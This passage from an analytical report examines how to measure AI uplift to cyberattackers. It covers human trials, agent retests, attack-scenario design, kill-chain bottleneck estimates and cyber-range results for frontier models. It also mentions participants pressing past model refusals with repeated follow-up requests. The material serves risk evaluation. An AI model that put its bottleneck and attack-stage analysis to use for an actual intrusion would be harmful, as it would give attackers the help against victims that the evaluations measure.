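These differences do not settle how to weigh many small gains against one large attack. If a model lets each of 20,000 petty criminals carry out one extra fraud a year, and each fraud costs its victim $50,000, the total loss is $1 billion. Another model might let a single group cause the same loss in one attack. An evaluation of one typical attacker would find slight uplift in the first case and large uplift in the second. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no agreed definition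 of "significant" uplift, and a definition that considers only individual attackers would miss the combined loss from the 20,000 frauds.

Banks and police have more chances to interrupt a long series of frauds than a single sudden attack, which is a reason to give the frauds less weight but not to leave them out.

### Trials with human attackers

The most direct way to measure uplift is to have people attack a practice system with and without a model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) reports an early trial of this kind, using Meta's Llama 3 405B. Sixty-two Meta employees each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with it. Half specialized in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

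With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The specialists completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each, and one of them said the AI was "as bad as I am" at such challenges. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

The design was weak. Everyone used the model second, so participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. Other problems would have made the benefit look smaller. Some sessions overlapped with scheduled meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because observers were recording them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only a large effect.

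A later trial, which UK AISI commissioned from the research organization RAND, avoided order effects by randomly assigning people to groups. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half of them could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

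Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical skills. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. The differences in whole-chain completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed.

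A small trial can easily produce an 18-point difference by chance. Suppose that 8 out of 40 novices succeed without AI and 15 out of 40 succeed with it (again, invented figures). The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +37. This result is as compatible with no benefit as with a benefit twice as large as the one observed. A developer that reads "not statistically significant" as "no uplift" could release a dangerous model because its trial was too small.

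The Frontier Model Forum gives the same warning about negative results, and adds that trials can also make an attack too easy. The organizers tell participants what to attack and set up a place to do it, while a real attacker would have to work out both alone.

In the RAND trial, the novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, a pattern that matters more for a threshold than the completion rates. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, a model may increase the number of people who try hacking seriously, even if it does little to improve each person's odds of success. A trial that recruits its participants cannot measure that effect properly, because the organizers decide how many people take part.

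Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals from the models' safeguards, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up requests. The result therefore applies to models with safeguards on. An attacker using an open-weight model without them might have gained more.

### From chatbots to agents

The RAND trial was out of date within four weeks of publication. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models can run commands themselves. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. Human participants in the RAND trial had almost never solved the harder challenges,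 even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot.

This is strong evidence that the 2025 results no longer describe what a novice can do, but it doesn't measure uplift, because no group of novices used the agent. In at least one case, a model also used progress that another model had already made on the target, so that run may have been easier than a participant's attempt. The targets were also passive systems that nobody was defending.

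A live contest may help explain why the change was so abrupt. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 contestants an AI assistant during a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 new challenges. They also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, and the best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. Contestants often limited their assistant's usefulness by making vague requests and leaving out context. Some who knew little about hacking but a lot about using AI still achieved competitive scores.

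Tang and colleagues also didn't measure uplift, because they compared people to AI agents rather than people with AI to people without it. But their finding suggests that a trial in which people and models work together may underestimate the danger, since a novice could do better by handing the whole task to the model.

Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, published a larger comparison of 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of the others overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5%. Less experienced teams struggled to check the AI's work, which seems to conflict with the larger gains RAND found for novices. However, Hack The Box did not assign teams at random, and those that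 chose to enter with an agent may have been better prepared in other ways, so the ratios don't isolate the agents' contribution.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned human attackers to work with or without the AI agents of 2026. For current models, the most important number in an outcome threshold, how much the model adds for a given attacker, is therefore an estimate based on older trials and on tests of agents working alone.

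### Whether attackers would use the model

Even a perfect trial would show only what attackers could do with a model if they used it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that risk also depends on how many attackers adopt a tool and how much harm they can do with it. They expect attackers to adopt AI if it reduces costs, allows many more attacks at once, requires little expertise, or helps them evade defenses. The impact then depends on who the attackers are, whether the method is new, and whether it lets more people take part in attacks.

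Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. Language models write fluent messages cheaply, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. They infer that writing the messages was probably not the bottleneck. This is plausible, though one can't tell from counts of reported attacks whether each message had become more effective. They also acknowledge that attackers may have adopted the models gradually.

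Lukošiūtė and Swanda then assessed chatbots as assistants to hackers. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask, phrased them neutrally, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, but only 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. They judged the risk to be moderate because the chatbots sped up familiar techniques but didn't greatly increase the scale of attacks or enable complete novices to carry them out.

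That conclusion was reasonable for the chatbots of 2024, although none of the 100 questions concerned initial access or lateral movement, where attackers often get stuck. By the paper's own criteria, it doesn't hold for the agents of 2026. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that agents still took "immense skill" to build and that wider adoption might follow if they became easier to build. In the RAND retest, anyone able to install Claude Code could have run the attacks, and they cost very little. An agent that needs so little supervision also makes it easier for one person to run many attacks at once. It is less clear whether it helps attackers evade defenses, because the RAND challenges had no defenders.

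Their broader argument still holds, since the retest doesn't show how many people will use agents in this way. But the argument is of limited help to developers setting a threshold. A developer has to decide before releasing a model, when nobody has adopted it, and its decisions about price, safeguards and open weights will affect how many attackers do. Low adoption of earlier, less useful models is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

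### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, so the uplift to attackers overstates the net change in risk. In a study of 58 people, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), participants working with a language model wrongly flagged fewer legitimate emails as phishing and missed fewer network intrusions. AI can also speed up the response to a real attack. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

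Companies benefit unevenly from using a model for defense, so it would be a mistake to subtract an average defensive benefit from the attackers' gain. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's chance of breaking into a company from 10% to 20%. A company that uses the same model to stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed brings the chance back down to 10%. Another company, with one overworked administrator and no budget for AI, still faces the full 20%, and the attacker can choose to target that company instead.

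Costs may widen this gap. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power to run. Defenders may be unable to afford it for every system they protect, while an attacker can concentrate on a few. An attacker can also exploit a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but a defender who finds it is safe only after someone has written a fix and installed it on every affected machine.

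## Choosing attack scenarios and finding the steps where AI matters

A developer can measure what a model adds only for a particular attack, so before testing starts, someone has to decide which attacks to consider, how precisely to describe them, and which stages a model might change. If they choose the wrong attack, even a well-run test can produce a falsely reassuring result.

### What a scenario has to specify

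The scenario "a ransomware gang uses AI to attack a company" is too vague to test. One tester might build a network like a dental practice's and another might build one like an airline's, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A usable scenario has to state how good the target's defenses are, how the attacker gets in and what the attacker wants, in addition to the attacker, resources, target, steps and harm.

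*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nine scenarios to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks. It describes one of them, a ransomware case, in unusual detail. The table gives the main elements of that case and divides the attack into broad stages.

| Element | Ransomware case |
|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A criminal group of about ten people that rents its ransomware from a larger gang |
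| **Resources** | About $1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the victim |
| **Target** | A firm with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million that needs its computers to operate |
| **Defense level** | Sound basic security and good protection against the most common attacks |
| **Entry route** | A known flaw in a system that the firm exposes to the internet and has not updated |
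| **Stages** | Reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement, then copying and encrypting data |
| **Objective** | A ransom of about $100,000, in return for unlocking the data and not publishing it |
| **Harm** | Economic losses, in dollars |

Changing any row can change the assessment of a model. This group already rents working ransomware, so a model that writes more of it adds little, but the same model might supply what a lone criminal lacks. If the firm had installed every update, a model that is good at exploiting known flaws would no longer help anyone get in.

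A more detailed scenario also represents fewer attackers. To estimate how many groups fit the description, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 that rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 had the right size and skill, that 80 of those went after firms of this size, that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that about 10 of the 32 got in through a software flaw. The inputs are rough, and the final number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. Still, a scenario precise enough to test may describe only one in seventy of the groups that worry a developer. The developer then has to judge whether the result would also hold for the others, such as a group that buys stolen passwords.

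Scenarios also go out of date. According to Murray and colleagues, the Cl0p gang was once known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. Testing whether a model can help encrypt a network would be a poor way to measure how much it could help a gang that only steals data.

### From a decision to a capability

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that test designers should begin with the decision that the results will inform. In their running example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that the system could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

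The official first decides how the results will be used. Experts will interpret them, and they need to cover only the coming year and the official's own state. This rules out some scenarios. For example, a state without nuclear plants doesn't need a scenario about attacking one. The official then considers only insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators.

Next, the test designers look for critical capabilities, the ones that would help these attackers most. Gekker and colleagues describe three kinds: those that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. An insider can already program and knows the target, so programming help and outside reconnaissance hardly matter. The designers choose lateral movement, combined with the ability to keep running malicious code along the way.

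Finally, they set a threshold, which the system crosses if 10% of its attempts produce code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. The test can include the security products that the state requires its infrastructure operators to install, because code those products would stop poses little danger.

The example shows how strongly the early choices shape the test. If the official had worried about outsiders, initial access would have been an obvious capability to examine, but the insider test does not cover it. This is a weakness in the example, because deploying the system would presumably make it available to outsiders too, so a pass on the insider test would not justify a general decision to deploy.

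The 10% figure also needs a justification, which Gekker and colleagues don't provide. The risk it represents depends largely on how many times an insider can try. If failures go unnoticed, an employee who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the first failure gets the employee arrested, the chance stays at 10%.

Google DeepMind similarly starts with harms and derives tests from them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that threat modeling should produce realistic descriptions of the most plausible paths to severe harm, along with the expected damage. Developers can use those descriptions to identify capabilities that serve as proxies for the risk. If a model scores badly on tests of these capabilities, the developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm and needs no special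 safeguards. Shah and colleagues caution that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. The argument also fails if the developer has overlooked an important path.

### Why the list is never complete

Murray and colleagues describe attacks by actor, target and *vector*, the sequence of events that turns a threat into harm. They use five levels of actor, from hobbyists to the best cyber units of leading states, and four groups of targets. For vectors, they start with seven attack types from a Google DeepMind study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025).

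These categories alone give 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 combinations. Adding three levels of defense and three entry routes would bring the total to 1,260, and distinguishing between a model that advises a person and one that acts alone would double it to 2,520. Many of these combinations make no sense, but even a tenth of them would be 252 scenarios, compared with the three cyber scenarios in Meta's framework.

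Each scenario takes a lot of work. For the ransomware case, Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each expert made 50 estimates of how AI at different levels of ability would change the attack, then revised them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five security experts.

The same difficulty arises within a single skill. Gekker and colleagues point out that a set of tests can't include every kind of vulnerability, and that small changes, such as a different coding style or irrelevant information, can noticeably change a model's success rate. They recommend using varied, overlapping tests so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the overall assessment.

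Murray and colleagues used four filters to narrow many combinations down to nine scenarios. They favored attacks that have been common, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Small or medium-sized firm or regional bank | Redirecting invoice payments after phishing |
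| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized organization with valuable data | Getting in with bought passwords, stealing data and demanding money |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized firm | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Organized criminal group | Bank, retailer, telecom or internet company | Flooding online services with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
| Organized criminal group | Small or medium-sized firm; large firm *(two scenarios)* | Ransomware |
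| State-level group | Regional power company; multi-state power company *(two scenarios)* | Sabotage that causes blackouts |
| Top unit of a leading state | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Theft of designs and program secrets |

The two pairs were chosen because comparing a small target with a large one may show whether AI lets the same attacker take on better-defended victims.

The set is sensible, but six of the nine scenarios concern organizations with money or data. None concerns transport and emergency services, although these are one of the four target groups. The set would not cover an attack that stopped a city from dispatching ambulances, for example.

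The realism filter can also remove attacks that a threshold is supposed to catch. Murray and colleagues exclude hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally can't carry them out. That may be true without AI, but a model that enabled hobbyists to do so would be alarming. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their method, which compares risk with and without AI. If no beginner has attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. A developer could keep a separate list of such attacks and check only whether a model makes them feasible.

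Filtering by expected uplift is somewhat circular, because researchers check whether AI helps only in scenarios where they already expect it to. According to the later estimates, the AI of 2025 increased the risk in only seven of the nine scenarios, which showed that the filter had wrongly included two. But if the filter wrongly excludes a scenario, nobody tests it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an attack takes place.

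Even removing duplicate scenarios can hide differences in where AI helps. Breaking in through a software flaw and logging in with a bought password can lead to identical ransomware attacks, but a model that excels at exploiting flaws would help with only the first.

Developers could partly compensate by asking skilled testers to look for harmful uses without giving them a scenario, but few promise to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks, and most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

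### Checking the set against past attacks

Past attacks provide another check. NotPetya is a good test because it fits so few categories. In June 2017, destructive software spread from a compromised Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. Western governments blamed the Russian military.

None of the nine scenarios closely matches NotPetya. Its attacker resembles the state-level groups that target power companies, but it wasn't aimed at the power grid. It locked computers as ransomware does, but its purpose wasn't to make money. Above all, no scenario involves software that spreads by itself from one organization to the next. NotPetya spread this way, which is why it did so much damage to companies the attackers may never have meant to hit.

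The gap seems to have arisen when Murray and colleagues revised Google DeepMind's list of attack types. The original list had a broad malware category, which included self-spreading programs such as NotPetya. Murray and colleagues reasonably objected that some of the categories were not whole attacks. Phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack. They replaced the categories with fuller descriptions, such as ransomware and industrial sabotage, but left out self-spreading malware.

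By contrast, the 2015 attack that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine matches the regional power company scenario quite well. A developer could check other major attacks in the same way, filling in the elements of each and comparing them with the nearest scenario. Adding a new scenario for every mismatch would soon turn the set into a catalog. NotPetya probably does need its own scenario, because it differs in how it spread, and a model that made such software easier to write could cause enormous harm.

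Comparing the scenarios with past attacks can reveal a missing scenario, but it can't prove that the set is complete. The comparison is a stricter test if the people who wrote the scenarios didn't work from those same attacks.

### Google DeepMind's study of attack chains

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to use evidence to choose both attacks and tests. They were dissatisfied with existing evaluations, which often measured isolated skills. A company can't tell from a model's high score in reverse engineering, for instance, which attacks to expect or what to defend.

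They proposed looking at costs instead. In their view, the main danger was that AI would make the slow, expensive or highly skilled stages of an attack much cheaper. They compared their method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, a developer could track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve.

To choose attack scenarios, Rodriguez and colleagues analyzed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, spanning more than 20 countries. Attackers had asked for help with researching targets and known vulnerabilities, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, writing scripts, and finding sensitive documents in large collections of data. The researchers also used incident records from Google's security business, Mandiant, and a database of major cyber events. They then selected attacks that were common, severe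 and likely to benefit from AI.

The records of AI use seem to come largely from known state-backed groups using Google's own model, Gemini. They are valuable evidence of what such groups ask for, but much weaker evidence about ordinary criminals or people who use other models. A recorded request also doesn't show that the answer helped.

The result was seven representative attack chains. Three are phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. The other four are *denial-of-service* attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic; *man-in-the-middle* attacks, which secretly intercept communication between two parties; *SQL injection*, which makes a website's database run the attacker's commands; and *cross-site scripting*, which plants malicious code in a web page for visitors' browsers to run.

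Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the bottlenecks. They drew up an initial list from Mandiant's reconstructions of real attacks, then checked it with a survey about thirteen major attacks since 2010, including NotPetya, the Ukrainian power grid attack and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Ten offensive security specialists at Google estimated what a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attacks without AI. Each specialist reviewed two attacks and gave a range of working days and direct expenses for every stage. A second specialist reviewed or commented on each set of estimates.

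Rodriguez and colleagues used the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain. They converted the working days for each stage into money at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Bottleneck in how many of 13 attacks | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares malware and other tools | 9 | 36% |
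| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run malicious code | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | Directs compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |

The work that took the most resources usually came before the attacker interacted with the target's network. In testing, evaluators had focused mostly on exploitation, which was a bottleneck in only four of the thirteen attacks.

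The estimates are fragile. One or two people made the initial estimates for each attack, and they were based on Google salaries, which a criminal group doesn't pay. A single case can also dominate an average. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software update. The 10% cutoff for a bottleneck is also low. If all seven stages cost the same, each would take 14% of the total, and all seven would count as bottlenecks.

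All thirteen attacks got far enough to become famous, so the survey can't show where most attackers fail. Nine out of ten attackers can fail at a stage even if it takes little effort to attempt.

After identifying the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, the company where Gekker and colleagues work. Because the challenges were not public, a model was unlikely to have seen the solutions during training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, others to avoid detection or to pursue a broader goal in a simulated network. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

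The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on evading detection and related skills, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages are based on few challenges, so 11% could mean one success in nine. The model often failed because it made simple mistakes in its commands, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of something that didn't work.

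Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities. The claim about breakthrough abilities follows fairly well from the scores. The claim about speed and scale depends more on judgment, since the study reports how many challenges the model solved, not how much time or money it would have saved an attacker.

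These scores are now out of date. During 2025, results on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Murray and colleagues. In 2026, Claude Code solved all of the challenges in the RAND retest, and GPT-6 Astra completed the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range in every finished run. These are different tests, so they don't show how many of the 50 challenges a current model would solve. But a model that can complete a long attack in a protected network has overcome much of what stopped Gemini 2.0 Flash.

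The cost estimates are less outdated because they describe attacks without AI. They can still serve as a baseline, although their small sample remains a problem.

### Multiplying the stages

Besides cost, analysts can use the chance of success to find the stages where AI matters. As in the instrument maker example, the chance of completing the whole attack is P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of success at one stage, given success at all earlier stages.

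Suppose, for illustration, that the five stages of the ransomware case have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The chance of completing all five is their product, 1.8%. A model that raises the third probability from 0.3 to 0.9 triples that chance to 5.4%, while one that raises the last from 0.6 to 0.9 increases it by only half, to 2.7%.

Raising one stage's probability of success from p to p′ multiplies the overall chance of success by p′/p, so a model that improves only that stage can raise the overall chance by at most a factor of 1/p. Even a perfect model could not quite double the overall chance by improving only the last stage. The stages with the lowest probabilities offer the most room for uplift, so testers should generally examine them first.

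If a model improves two stages, the gains multiply. With both improvements above, the attack succeeds 8.1% of the time, or 4.5 times as often as before. Murray and colleagues divide the credit for such joint gains with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. For gains that multiply, they work on a logarithmic scale, where each stage's contribution is the logarithm of its own gain. In the example, the third stage gets log 3 / log 4.5, or 73% of the credit, and the last stage gets 27%.

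Murray and colleagues divide attacks into the 14 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK. In their scenarios, AI gave the most uplift to initial access, execution (getting malicious code to run) and impact (the final damage or disruption), though the pattern varied considerably between scenarios. Most of the estimates came from a language model playing the role of security experts. In the ransomware case, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of human experts'. This is encouraging, but neither set of estimates has been compared with real attacks.

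### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the attacker has only one way through each stage, but an attacker who fails to exploit a flaw may try a stolen password. If two independent routes work with probabilities a and b, and the attacker can try both, the stage succeeds with probability a + b − ab. With 0.3 for the flaw and 0.2 for the password, that is 44%. If a model raises the flaw's probability to 0.9, the total rises to 92%. The attacker's chances of passing the stage roughly double, rather than tripling as they would under the simple formula.

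A model can also be more dangerous than a test suggests, because it may fail at the one route in the scenario but do well at another. Murray and colleagues allow for several techniques within a stage, but they do not model entirely different paths through a network.

Success at one stage also often goes together with success at the next. Suppose half of all firms have weak security throughout, and an attacker passes each of five stages with a probability of 0.8. The other half have strong security, and the probability is 0.2. A tester who measures each stage separately across all firms will find an average of 0.5 and calculate an overall success rate of 0.5⁵, about 3%. The true rate is about 16%, because almost all the successful attacks are on firms with weak security.

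The error here comes from the tests rather than the formula, which uses the probability of each stage given success at the earlier ones. A tester who starts every stage on a fresh machine doesn't measure that probability. Separate tests can also err in the other direction. An intruder who gets in clumsily may leave traces that alert the defenders two stages later, and a fresh machine has no such traces.

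The formula also leaves out savings that do not affect success, such as the hours that model B saved the gang in the earlier comparison. If weaponization accounts for 36% of the cost of an attempt and a model makes it free, the same budget pays for about 1.6 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.64).

Even this calculation depends on how the attacker works. Murray and colleagues distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of potential victims, from an attack on a single target. A gang that prepares its tools once and uses them against 1,000 firms spends little on preparation per firm. Free preparation would barely increase the number of firms it can afford to attack, but it might let groups that could not pay for the tools start campaigns.

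This helps explain why the two studies point to different stages. Reconnaissance and preparation are prominent in Google DeepMind's survey because they cost attackers a lot. Murray and colleagues sometimes set the probability of success at these stages to 100%, reasoning that an attacker who fails at them never launches an attack. In those cases, their estimates can reflect AI's help with preparation only as more attempts or better odds at later stages. A developer that relied on success rates alone could easily miss that help.

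### Publishing scenarios or keeping them secret

Outsiders can find the gaps in a set of scenarios only if they can see the set. Murray and colleagues published their list, so readers can see that it lacks attacks on transport and fits NotPetya poorly. They also published specific numbers, partly so that other experts could say exactly where they disagreed.

Stelling and colleagues found that the commitments in developers' own frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. Some commitments also appear to have weakened over time without a clear justification. A published scenario would make such changes easier to spot. For example, anyone could see if the scenario's target had changed from an ordinary firm to a hardened one.

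Security is a legitimate reason to withhold a complete sequence of working steps or a precise account of where a model helps most, because either would be useful to an attacker. But the broad stages of an attack are already public. Much of the ransomware case comes from reports published by government agencies and security companies, and criminals would learn very little new from a description at the level of detail in the table above.

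The case for withholding the test tasks is stronger, because a model trained on published tasks may pass them from memory rather than skill. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that passed a hacking challenge by giving the contents of a file it had never opened, evidently because the challenge was in its training data.

Neither reason applies to the basic facts of a scenario. A developer could publish the attacker, resources, target, defense level, entry route, broad stages, objective and harm, while keeping the tasks and test network details private. An independent tester with access to both could confirm that the private tasks match the public description. Meta's published cyber scenarios also leave out the attacker, though naming a type of attacker seems unlikely to help anyone carry out an attack.

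## Running an attack from start to finish in a test network

To test a scenario, someone has to build the network it describes, known as a cyber range. Testers then give an AI model a goal and let it work without help until it succeeds or runs out of budget. This exposes failures that separate tests of each stage would miss. For instance, a model may be able to steal passwords and log in to servers, but fail the full attack because it mixes up which password opens which server. However, most of the choices made in building a range make the attack easier than a real one.

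### From a scenario to a network

To simulate the theft from the instrument maker, testers might build three connected networks, one each for office staff, servers and engineers, and store the designs on an engineer's machine. The scenario's defense level determines which machines have the latest updates and whether any have software to detect intruders. The entry route determines where the model starts, such as outside the company or on an employee's computer. Testers also have to turn the scenario's objective into something a program can check, such as whether the model has retrieved a secret string of text hidden among the designs.

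Testers connect the model to a harness, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the output. During a long attack, the record of commands and output grows longer than the model can read at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes a setup that then replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by the model. If the summary leaves out a password that the model found hours earlier, the attack may fail for a reason that has little to do with hacking skill.

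Testers also limit how long the model can work, usually by setting a budget of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's tests, the budget covers everything the model reads as well as its reasoning and commands, so a model that keeps rereading a long record uses up even 100 million tokens surprisingly quickly.

The last choice is how to score a run. Testers can count the steps the model completes, or count only the runs in which it reaches the final objective.

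### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. During the run it can learn whether it has completed the attack, but it receives no signals about partial progress.

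Folkerts and colleagues at AISI introduced the range in a 2026 paper. They first tested seven models, none of which finished the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI published newer results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered GLM-5.2, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

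| Model | Results published | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, first version** | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| **GPT-5.5, first report** | Spring 2026 | Not given here | 2 of 10 |
| **GPT-5.5, second report** | May 2026 | Shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, newer version** | May 2026 | Shown only in a chart | 6 of 10 |
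| **GLM-5.2** | July 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| **Kimi K3** | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| **Leading US models (not named)** | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The two figures for Mythos Preview come from different *checkpoints*, or saved versions of the model. Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint after the first evaluation, and it completed the attack twice as often. The improvement is probably real, because the newer checkpoint also solved a second range that the earlier one had failed to solve. The results on The Last Ones would be weak evidence by themselves, because if both checkpoints had a true completion rate of 45%, ten runs of each would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

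GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in AISI's first evaluation, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported, and three times in the May update. AISI did not explain the change. It may have run the test again or rescored a run. Either way, the two results are compatible, because a model that completes the attack 25% of the time will finish exactly two runs out of ten in 28% of such tests and exactly three in 25%.

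The checkpoints matter more for a threshold than the GPT-5.5 discrepancy does. A developer that tests an early version of a model and releases a later one may be relying on a result that no longer applies, even if both versions share a name.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems, the equipment that runs physical machinery. The first Mythos checkpoint failed to complete it because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers. GPT-5.5 had the same problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These failures are therefore almost no evidence of whether either model could sabotage industrial equipment. Testers could find out by starting some runs at a later stage of the attack. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

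As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no evaluation of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on these two ranges. The GPT-6 Astra results that AISI announced on 1 December came from its harder range, Zero Energy. The older range can still show how quickly weaker models are catching up. Kimi K3 completed it once, only about three months after Mythos Preview first did, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights publicly.

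### Average steps and complete attacks

Models can rank differently by average number of steps completed than by number of complete attacks. If one model always completes 24 of the 32 steps, and another completes all 32 in half of its runs but stops after step 8 in the rest, the first has the higher average, 24 against 20. But only the second ever takes over the network.

The published averages also don't show how far the failed runs got. The first Mythos checkpoint completed about 220 steps across ten runs, 96 of them in its three complete attacks, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps. The same calculation gives about 15 steps for Kimi K3's nine failed runs. Opus 4.6, which never completed the attack, averaged 16.

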